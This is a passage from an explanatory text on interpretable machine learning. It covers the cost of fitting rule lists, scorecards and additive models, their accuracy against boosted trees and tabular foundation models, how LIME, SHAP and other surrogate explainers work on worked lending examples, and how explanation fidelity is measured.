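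Pairwise terms make the model harder to read. To see how age affects a prediction, the reader needs the age curve and every heatmap that includes age. The split between the curve and the heatmaps is also partly arbitrary, because a developer could add an amount to the age curve and subtract it from a heatmap without changing any prediction. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, but Rudin and colleagues note that additive models usually have no more than a few pairwise terms, whereas a tree can combine many conditions along one path.

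### What it takes to fit these models

Limits on size make these models hard to fit. The number of rules or features changes in whole steps, so an algorithm cannot improve the model through small adjustments, as it can when training a neural network. It has to search through separate candidates, whose number grows rapidly as features are added. Finding the best decision tree is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. CORELS and RiskSLIM often succeed anyway because they can discard most candidates on real data, but the search soon slows down as models get larger. On data about police stops in New York, CORELS took under a second to find a list of two rules when λ, the penalty per rule, was 0.04. With λ = 0.0025, it took about 27 minutes and found lists of six to ten rules.

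In 2021, Rudin and colleagues reported that the best methods for trees could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features within about ten minutes, while those for point scores needed up to an hour for a similar task. Measurements such as age make the problem larger, because these methods need yes/no features and each possible cutoff ("under 30", "under 31") adds another. Additive models are easier because boosted trees work reliably with little adjustment. The difficulty is keeping the curves few and smooth.

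People also have to decide what would make the model interpretable for its users, and they may not know until they have seen a few attempts. Rudin and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants a point score for seizures and has 70 variables. Her first attempt, made by rounding, uses a single feature and predicts poorly. She then realises that the score should depend on age and keep false alarms below 20 percent, so she adds these requirements and runs the search again. Repeating the search like this is slow if each run takes an hour. Rudin says one collaborator spent months trying to build a score by hand.

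Rudin concedes that when the data are clean and complete, an opaque model is much easier to produce than an interpretable one, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, the extra work still costs less than a flawed model.

### Where they stop being readable

A rule list becomes harder to follow with every rule, because each rule applies only to people the earlier rules missed. To know who falls under rule 40, a reader has to keep 39 exceptions in mind. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. One decision from a large decision tree can still be explained briefly, because its path may contain only a few questions, but nobody can take in the whole model. A model can also be too short. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people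 resist very simple accounts of complicated matters.

Correlated features make the curves hard to interpret even in a small additive model. Suppose one curve is for weight and another for waist size, which tend to rise and fall together. Raising one curve and lowering the other by a matching amount hardly changes the predictions, so the data barely determine how to divide the effect between them. Two equally accurate models could therefore have quite different curves, and a flat curve for weight would not show that weight is irrelevant. Each curve still shows exactly what the model computes, but a doctor who treats the weight curve as a finding about weight itself may be misled.

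### Questions that are hard even for simple models

A person who receives a decision may want to know more than how the model calculated it, such as which of her facts were enough to settle the result. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard such questions are to answer for models with yes/no features. In the table, "easy" means that the computing time grows only moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee this.

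| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the result? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the result? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many people who share these facts would get a yes? | Easy | Hard, but easy with small whole-number weights | Hard |

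The third question is easy to answer for a point score, as the case of the woman who screened positive for sleep apnoea shows. Her age and hypertension guarantee the result, because any patient with both scores at least 8 − 6 = 2 points. A program can find this set by ranking her facts by the points they add and keeping the highest until no change in the others could reverse the result.

The path through a tree guarantees the prediction, but it may include facts that make no difference. The 30-year-old man reached rule 3 of the Florida list because rules 1 and 2 did not apply to him, yet his five offences were enough on their own, since the list predicts a new charge for everyone with more than three. This is obvious in a list of three rules, but in a tree with hundreds of branches, a program may have to test an enormous number of combinations of facts to find the shortest reason.

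RiskSLIM has the advantage in the last row of the table. Restricting its points to small whole numbers lets people add them in their heads, and also makes it easy for a program to count how many combinations of facts reach each total.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) extended this work to additive models in *Additive Models Explained* and found that the difficulty depends heavily on the inputs. If each feature can take only a few values, the smallest sufficient set of facts is easy to find, even when every curve comes from a neural network, because a program can check each curve at every value. With continuous features, finding this set remains easy for smooth curves made of simple polynomials, but Bassan and colleagues class it as hard for curves made by neural networks or boosted trees. In practice this matters less for explainable boosting machines, whose developers usually sort each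 feature into a limited number of bins before training.

Some questions remain hard to answer even for these models. One common way to score features uses Shapley values, which average how much a feature changes the output over all the combinations of other features that could already be known. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of a feature for an additive model's sum is easy to compute. It is the height of the feature's curve at the person's value minus the curve's average height. Shapley values for the yes/no decision based on that sum are hard to compute in general, because the cutoff makes the output no longer additive. For example, ten extra points don't change the decision for an applicant who had already passed.

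It is also hard in general to tell whether a feature can ever affect a decision. Suppose a lender requires at least 6 points and every feature is worth an even number except one, which is worth 1. That one point can never change a decision, because no applicant can have exactly 5 points without it. A reader of the scorecard would assume it counts.

The claim that an interpretable model is its own explanation therefore holds for how the model reached an output, which a reader can work out by redoing the calculation, but not for every question about what would have been enough or what could ever matter. Barceló and colleagues caution that their results describe the worst case and that their measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human understanding. A person can often answer such questions too for a three-rule list or a five-line scorecard.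 A larger model requires a program, but the program can work from the model itself instead of a surrogate that imitates it, and its answer is exact if it finishes.

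## What accuracy the restriction costs

If readable models predicted as well as opaque ones, the restriction's main drawback would be the extra work of building them. Many researchers assume that readable models predict worse. Rudin reproduces a chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

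Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is mainly about tables with meaningful features, such as age or the number of late payments. She writes that on such data, neural networks and boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) often do no better than much simpler models once analysts have prepared the data properly. Because she says "necessarily" and "often", results from a few datasets could neither refute her nor show that simple models are usually as accurate as opaque ones.

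### Power cables, rearrests and loans

Part of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables laid in the nineteenth century. With the data held fixed, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, and complex methods such as boosting did not improve on logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no outcomes. But the power company's engineers could discuss a logistic regression model with the researchers, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate final models were small, with meaningful features.

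A comparison of algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit. A team could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque model on the cleaned data, but in New York that would have gained little.

Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule list that CORELS found for Broward County. It raises false alarms and misses rearrests about as often as COMPAS does. The list uses three facts about a person, while COMPAS uses more than 130, which creates more chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the answers, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

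The comparison is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general. COMPAS is a hand-made score that is secret rather than complicated, so matching its accuracy does not prove that three rules can match the best neural network anyone could train on the same records. Rudin relies on other studies for that claim, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted rearrest about equally well under several definitions of rearrest.

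Credit scoring provides a more direct test. In 2018 FICO asked contest entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead. According to Rudin, the interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones, and her team's entry won one of the prizes.

These examples come largely from the work of one advocate, Rudin, who may have happened to work on problems that favoured her case. She raises a similar concern about the other side's results. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains or none, so researchers have a motive to choose favourable datasets and put little effort into tuning the simple methods they compare against.

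### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect similar results elsewhere. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. In 2001 he named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Breiman also believed that accuracy generally requires complex models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it usually doesn't when many models fit the data about equally well.

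Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea precise. For a given class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error of the best model + θ

where θ is a small margin that the developer chooses. If the best model gets 30 percent of the training cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 31 percent wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

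For a lender that wants to predict repayment, the argument has four steps:

1. Repayment depends partly on chance. Two people with identical applications may have different outcomes because one of them later falls ill, and no model can predict that from the application.
2. A very flexible model fits such accidents in the training data, so it does worse on new borrowers.
3. The developer sees the poor test results and switches to a less flexible class of models. In this smaller class, a larger share of the models do about as well as the best one.
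4. When many models are good, some of them are probably simple, because simple models can come close to many complicated ones.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate the last step with an artificial case in which 500 simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1 percent of the complex models are good, the chance that none of the simple ones is good is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. If only one complex model in 100,000 is good, that chance is over 99 percent.

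Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real scorecards and short trees are not a random sample. For realistic model classes, they must also assume that every complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model's predictions changes its measured error only slightly.

A developer can't check directly how many models will do well on future cases. But Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several quite different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. The search may still be slow, because the argument shows only that a good simple model is likely to exist.

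When there are many good models, the choice among them is also partly arbitrary, as with the CORELS lists that gave a 24-year-old opposite predictions. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model they find most sensible without losing accuracy. But a person's prediction can then depend on which model the experts pick.

### When labels contain no noise

The argument fails if a complicated rule determines every label without randomness. Suppose each case has ten yes/no features and is labeled "yes" whenever an odd number of them are true. If all combinations are equally common, any rule that tests fewer than ten features is right only half the time, and a decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to be right every time. The rule can be stated briefly, but no short tree or rule list approximates it well. A sufficiently flexible model could get every case right.

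In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees of increasing depth on artificial data and replaced the original labels with each tree's predictions, which removed the noise. They then trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model built from many small trees, and TabPFN to reproduce those labels. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions for a new one. It matched the labels more closely than the EBM did. Because a decision tree had generated the labels, a readable tree could have matched them too, at least when the generating tree was small.

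Rudin accepts this limit. She classes recognising objects in photographs as a problem without noise, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and she says the same of language. Neural networks dominate both fields, and the theory gives no reason to expect an equally accurate simple model in either. That does not prove that interpretability must reduce accuracy. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training pictures, which were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from.

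She makes a bolder claim about noisy problems. In 2025 she wrote that very complex networks had made no noticeable progress on many of them "because they can't". Recent benchmarks test this claim.

### How interpretable models compare with one another

The word "simple" covers models of very different power. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he had in mind linear models and the trees that CART builds greedily. She counts as simple any model that fits on a sheet of paper. That includes additive models, whose curves can follow patterns that a linear model's single weight per variable cannot.

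Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, measured such differences on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of them and a yes/no outcome in the other 79. They tested nine methods on the first task and seven on the second, and describe these as sixteen methods, although four appear in both groups. They tuned each method separately for each dataset and kept the models fairly small, for example by limiting trees to a depth of six.

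The methods ranked clearly at predicting numbers. EBMs did best, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), additive models whose curves come from neural networks, and linear models extended with squares and products of features. Plain linear models, decision trees and a method that averages the most similar past cases did worst. For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did poorly, but the rest were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues could not use a dataset's size, balance or other properties to predict which method would do best on it.

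All of the models were interpretable, so the study cannot show how much accuracy a lender would lose by giving up an opaque one. It does show that, among interpretable models, the more readable ones can be less accurate. Adding squares and products to a linear model improved its predictions but made the formula much longer. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but ranked lower on large ones. More training time did not help, and its formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's strong bias toward short formulas was the cause.

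Optimal trees also brought less benefit in these experiments than Rudin's writing suggests. GOSDT, which searches for the best tree, produced smaller trees than the greedy method, but the greedy trees predicted slightly better. GOSDT also took about 100 times as long to train. In general, the more expressive methods needed ten to a hundred times as much computation as the simplest ones.

Billa and colleagues then tested the models on cases that differed from the training data. For yes/no outcomes, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two. For numeric outcomes, they held back a quarter of the range, such as the highest values, and tested only on those cases. The ranking for numeric outcomes stayed mostly the same, with EBMs, symbolic regression and the neural additive models on top. Decision trees and the extended linear models did relatively worse, while linear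 models with a penalty on the size of their weights held up better. A lender that expects its pool of applicants to change should therefore not choose a model on ordinary test scores alone.

### Additive models against boosted trees and foundation models

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) did include opaque models. It compared 16 methods, including EBMs, on 51 datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. It summarised the results with Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict who will win. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a method rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss.

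The table gives ratings for some of the methods after tuning. Each entry except the random forest combines several versions of the same method. The last column, calculated from the ratings, shows how often each method should beat the EBM.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 80% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,489 | 76% |
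| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 1,414 | 67% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,292 | – |
| Random forest, default settings | Many trees that vote | 1,000 | 16% |

The additive model should do worse than the best boosted trees on about four datasets in five, but better than an untuned random forest, which is not interpretable, on about five in six. TabPFNv2 is stronger on small tables than its rating suggests. It could handle only datasets with up to 10,000 training cases, and on the 33 datasets within its limits it beat related methods by a large margin.

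Foundation models have improved quickly since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from the same benchmark, which by then had 99 entries. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had 1,626 points and tuned LightGBM had 1,410.5, so TabPFN-3 should beat LightGBM about 78 percent of the time. Adding this gap to LightGBM's earlier lead would put TabPFN-3 about 455 points above the EBM, or roughly fourteen wins for every loss. This estimate is rough because ratings depend on which other methods take part. LightGBM's own rating fell by about 120 points between the two tables.

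Lending is a noisy problem, and large networks now do well on it too. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by risk better than CatBoost did on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. Rudin's statement that complex networks cannot make a dent in noisy problems therefore looks too strong, though her more careful claim that the differences are often small still holds.

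This still holds because Elo ratings record how often a method wins, not by how much. Suppose one model classifies 81.2 percent of borrowers correctly and another 81.0 percent, and the gap is the same on every dataset. The first model would win every comparison, yet a lender with 10,000 applicants would make only 20 more mistakes with the second. Even that small difference in accuracy might matter in a hospital or at a larger lender.

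The ratings are also for one of the more permissive kinds of interpretable model, the EBM, which may use every feature in the table, with a curve for each. A five-line scorecard is much more limited. In the smoking experiment by Rossberg and colleagues, a limit of five features reduced accuracy by almost eight percentage points. The loss of accuracy depends at least as much on how short the model must be as on whether people can read it.

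Averages over many datasets don't show how much accuracy a particular bank or court would lose by using an interpretable model. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She also considers a stricter rule for certain high-stakes decisions, under which nobody could use an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. Either rule would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measurement, although a company selling an opaque model would have little reason to try hard to build an accurate interpretable one.

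### Using opaque models to build interpretable ones

Developers can also use an opaque model to build a readable one, and then use only the readable one to make decisions. Some recent methods for finding optimal decision trees use the predictions of opaque models to choose which trees to examine, which saves much of the computing. The result is still an ordinary small tree.

Jia and colleagues use a foundation model to improve additive models. The difficulty is choosing which features should share a term, since a table with 20 features has 1,140 possible groups of three in addition to the pairs. The usual method, called FAST, considers only pairs and picks them greedily. The alternative, called TabDistill, has four steps:

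1. Fit TabPFN to the dataset.
2. For each case, hide different combinations of features and record how TabPFN's prediction changes, to find groups of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.
3. Count how often each group turns up across the cases.
4. Give the most frequent groups to an EBM, which learns its own curves and joint terms from the data.

The final model contains no part of TabPFN, so nobody has to trust an explanation of the network. If a group found using TabPFN is useless, the EBM has an unnecessary term, but a reader can still see exactly what that term does.

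In a dataset of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found that longitude, latitude and model type interact, because prices vary with location differently for sports models than for others. FAST cannot find such an interaction. A term for three features is also harder to read than a pairwise term, because it doesn't fit on a single heatmap.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on datasets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. It helped most when the EBM was allowed only a few joint terms. For predicting numbers, they ranked nine ways of choosing terms, with 1 as the best rank. With one term, the method's average rank was 1.8, compared with 3.6 for FAST. With eight terms, the ranks were 4.2 and 4.9. On one of the measures for yes/no outcomes, FAST was slightly better with five or six terms.

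They also ranked six models by their average error in predicting numbers. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with four suggested terms 2.26, and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, 3.30. On these small tables, the readable EBM beat XGBoost, a strong opaque model, and came fairly close to TabPFN, the foundation model. It is unclear how much TabPFN's suggestions helped, because the ranking did not include an EBM without them.

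Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, keep the foundation model but make its last step readable. Their method, KernelICL, predicts with a weighted average of past cases' outcomes, giving more weight to the cases the network treats as similar to the new one. A doctor could therefore look up the earlier patients behind a prediction. On 55 datasets, KernelICL's average accuracy was 82.88 percent, compared with 83.05 percent for the original model.

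That small loss applies when the weights are spread over many cases. The most accurate versions spread them about as widely as if 29 percent of the training cases counted equally, which would be 290 out of 1,000 patients. When Miftachov and colleagues used only the five nearest cases, few enough for a doctor to read, accuracy fell to 81.28 percent. The doctor would still not know why the network treated those five patients as similar.

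## How an interpretable surrogate is fitted to an opaque model

A lender that keeps a neural network because it predicts better can still restrict the explainer to a readable model by fitting a surrogate to the network's outputs. Most methods only need to send inputs to the model and record its outputs, so they work on a neural network, a forest of a thousand trees or a secret formula that a vendor runs on its own computers.

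### LIME step by step

LIME, which produced the refused applicant's list of three factors, explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a classifier rates a restaurant review as negative. LIME then takes four steps:

1. It varies the input by making thousands of copies of the review, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. It queries the target and records the probability of "negative" for each copy.
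3. It weights the copies by nearness. A copy that lacks one word counts almost fully, while one that lacks most of the words counts for very little.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few terms to the recorded probabilities.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where L(f, g, π_x) is the sum, over all samples, of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

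- x is the case that needs explaining, here the original review.
- f is the target, and f(z) is its output for a sample z.
- g is a candidate explanation from a class of readable models, such as linear formulas.
- z′ is the same sample in simplified form, such as a list of the words present and absent.
- π_x(z) is the sample's weight, exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.
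- L is the explanation's total weighted error.
- Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with at most K terms and to infinity for longer ones.

The penalty Ω is the restriction on the explainer in mathematical form. Nothing in the objective limits f.

Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. It then fits their final weights by least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes because the network had to process every sample.

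Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. For one post, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A developer can tell from that list that the accuracy will not carry over to other texts.

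### A function small enough to check by hand

Nobody can work out the right explanation of a large network by hand, but a small function makes it possible to see what LIME computes. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by their savings (x1) and their time in their current job (x2). On both scales, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The score is

f = x1 + x2 + x1 × x2

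Raising x1 by a small amount d adds d directly and another d × x2 through the product, so the local slope for x1 is 1 + x2. The slope is 1 for someone with an average time in the job (x2 = 0), 2 for someone with x2 = 1, and 0 for someone with x2 = −1, whose savings have no effect.

Take an applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, whose score is 3. If LIME uses only samples very close to her, its formula is

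g = −1 + 2 × x1 + 2 × x2

If her savings rise to 1.1, both f and g give 3.2. But the formula holds only near her. For someone with x1 = −1 and x2 = −1, f gives −1 and g gives −5.

LIME's software sorts the values of each numerical feature into four bins by default. Patel (2026) turned binning off in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, so the weights are local slopes like the ones above.

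### SHAP divides up the prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a different kind of score, called SHAP. It starts from the target's average output and divides the gap between that average and one person's prediction among her features. The method reveals her features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. The changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value. For feature i out of M features, it is

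φᵢ = sum over all sets S that exclude i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

v(S) is the target's expected output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the lending example, suppose savings and time in the job vary independently. The average score is then 0. For the applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, revealing her savings raises the expected score from 0 to 1, and then revealing her time in the job raises it to 3. In the opposite order, time in the job adds 1 and savings add 2. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 1.5. For any applicant, the SHAP value of savings is x1 + x1 × x2/2.

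| Savings (x1) | Time in job (x2) | Score | LIME slope for savings | SHAP value of savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The applicant in the third row has low savings. LIME gives her savings a positive number and SHAP gives them a negative one, and both are correct. The LIME slope is positive because saving more would raise her score steeply. The SHAP value is negative because her low savings pulled her score down from the average. She needs the LIME slope to decide what to change and the SHAP value to understand why her score is low.

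Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, convert a LIME slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's distance from its average. For her savings this gives 2 × (−1) = −2, which has the same sign as the SHAP value but a different size. These contributions also need not add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. For the applicant in the first row they are 2 and 2, which add up to 4, but her score is only 3 above the average. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists this as a weakness of LIME, because a doctor cannot check whether the list of factors is complete.

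SHAP values always add up to the gap between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that they are the only additive scores with this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that leaves that feature's contribution equal or larger in every combination of features. But many ways of dividing up the gap give the right total, so a correct sum does not show that each feature's share is useful to the reader.

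With 20 features there are over a million sets S, so software usually estimates the values. Kernel SHAP does this with the same kind of regression as LIME but different weights. A sample that keeps k of the M original features gets the weight

(M − 1) / (number of ways to choose k features from M × k × (M − k))

With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to samples that keep one or three features and 0.125 to those that keep two. LIME would give very little weight to a sample that keeps only one, because it is so far from the original.

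### One surrogate for the whole model

To see how its network treats applicants in general, the lender can collect applications, record the network's score for each and train one readable model, either a small tree or an additive model, to predict those scores, so it doesn't need to know who repaid. Researchers call this distillation. The resulting model is a global surrogate. Unlike an additive model built with TabDistill, it does not take over the decisions.

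The type of surrogate determines which patterns it can represent. For the lending function, the best additive surrogate is x1 + x2. It leaves out the product because the effect of savings averages 1 across all applicants. It gives the applicant in the first row 2 points instead of 3, and it captures two thirds of the variation in scores. A tree can represent the interaction by splitting on time in the job and then on savings. If each feature took only the values 1 and −1, four leaves would reproduce the function exactly, but an interaction among many features could require a tree too large to read.

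Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the best additive summary of a model consists of one curve per feature, showing the average prediction at each value of that feature. Anything this summary misses is due to interactions between features. They conclude that explaining a complex model additively discards the same information as fitting an additive model from the start. This weakens the case for the surrogate, because the extra accuracy that justified keeping the opaque model may come from interactions that the explanation leaves out.

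Surrogates can also work by comparison. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, introduced ProtoSurE, a surrogate for large language models that sort texts into categories. It splits a text into sentences and compares each one with a set of prototypes, which users see as typical sentences from the training texts. In their example, a hotel review praises the room, the staff and the breakfast:

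| Closest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total for "positive" is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative", so the surrogate predicts that the language model will call the review positive.

Across four language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE predicted the target's label 89.6 percent of the time on average. Agreement was 98.4 percent for one Llama model on hotel reviews but 70.2 percent for a smaller Llama model on DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopaedia topics. The surrogate needs few examples, reaching 96.5 percent agreement with the first Llama model using 128 hotel reviews. In tests on three of the models, deleting the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked most important changed the target's decision in 16.5 percent of cases, compared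 with 13.2 percent for the best of four attribution methods.

ProtoSurE only partly satisfies the restriction on the explainer. A reader can check the multiplication and addition but can't see why a sentence scored 0.92 for cleanliness, because a neural network computes the similarities. Wei and colleagues tried between 10 and 4,000 prototypes and found that using more generally made the explanations more faithful, but 4,000 are too many for a reader to review. On average, the surrogate's label differs from the language model's for about one text in ten, so for those texts it explains a decision the language model did not make.

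### Artificial samples unlike real data

LIME and Kernel SHAP both query the target about cases that may never occur. LIME usually changes each feature without regard to the others, and Kernel SHAP combines some of one person's values with some of another's, so either could produce a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the target was never trained on such people, so it is extrapolating when it gives outputs for them. The surrogate must still fit those outputs. A developer can even build a target that misleads explainers of this kind.

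Correlated features also make it unclear what hiding a feature means. Suppose a model's output is an applicant's time in the job, age always rises in step with it, and both equal 1 for a certain applicant. One version of SHAP replaces a hidden feature with values from randomly chosen people. Age scores 0, which is right for this formula, but the calculation includes impossible combinations of age and time in the job. Another version uses only values that fit the features already revealed. Revealing age then also reveals time in the job, so each feature gets half the credit, even though the model never uses age. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but their practical methods often approximate it in the first. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a Shapley value means little unless the report specifies which version produced it.

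One remedy for unrealistic samples is to train another model to generate realistic ones. Someone then has to check that model too, and if it is a neural network, people can no longer follow the explainer's procedure.

### Settings that change the result

LIME samples at random, so its explanation of a prediction can change from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the noise. Patel measured the variation by repeatedly explaining the same 120 predictions of a random forest that uses census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Between two runs, age's share of all the scores typically changed five times as much with LIME as with Kernel SHAP. Even so, the three most important features usually stayed the same.

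Part of SHAP's advantage may come from its larger number of queries. Patel gave LIME 5,000 samples per explanation, while Kernel SHAP used 1,500 combinations of features with 40 background cases each, or 60,000 queries. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) ran LIME with only 200 samples. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so with other settings equal, 200 samples would give about five times as much random error as Patel's 5,000.

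The kernel width σ matters even when there is no noise. LIME's default, according to *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), is 0.75 × √n, where n is the number of features. The experiment with 200 samples used 0.1. To see what difference this makes for the lending function, suppose LIME draws samples from the whole population, with both features following a bell curve, and then weights them by nearness. For a person with x2 = 1, the fitted slope for savings is

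1 + 1/(1 + σ²/2)

With σ = 0.1, the fitted slope is 1.995, almost exactly the local slope of 2. With the default σ for two features (about 1.06), the fitted slope is 1.64. As σ grows, it approaches 1, which is right for an average applicant but not for this one. For a person with x2 = −1, the default σ gives a slope of 0.36, although more savings would not change the score.

A narrow width makes the result noisier, because few samples then have much weight. With many features, almost every sample is far from the case in some respect, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the width is then especially hard to set.

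A more flexible surrogate can reduce the problem. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaced LIME's linear formula with a nonlinear one and also changed the sampling. The new surrogates matched their targets more closely and more consistently across cases. But a nonlinear formula is harder for an applicant to read than three weights.

### When methods disagree about the same case

People who use these tools often run several on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used them. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations.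 In 86 percent of answers, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Some conflicts are only apparent, as with the applicant whose low savings had a positive LIME slope and a negative SHAP value. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same reference point, the same way of hiding features and the same kind of samples. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their reference points, hiding methods and samples, and then rerunning each method with more samples to measure its error. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The checks require access to the target model, so a refused applicant who receives only the list of factors cannot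 carry them out.

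## How fidelity is measured and what the measurements show

Two explanation methods may agree on why a network refused a loan and still both be wrong. To check an explanation's fidelity, a developer has to compare it with the network itself. There are several ways to do this, and they can give very different results for the same explanation.

### Agreement, R² and deletion

For yes/no decisions, the usual score is the agreement rate, the share of decisions on which the surrogate matches the model. A surrogate can score high without explaining anything. If the bank's network refuses 90 percent of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with it 90 percent of the time. Rudin points out that even a better surrogate with the same score gives wrong explanations a tenth of the time, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is wrong.

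When the target outputs a number, researchers often use R²:

R² = 1 − (average of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

Here f is the target's output and g is the surrogate's. R² is 1 if the two always match, 0 if the surrogate does only as well as giving everyone the target's average score, and negative if it does worse.

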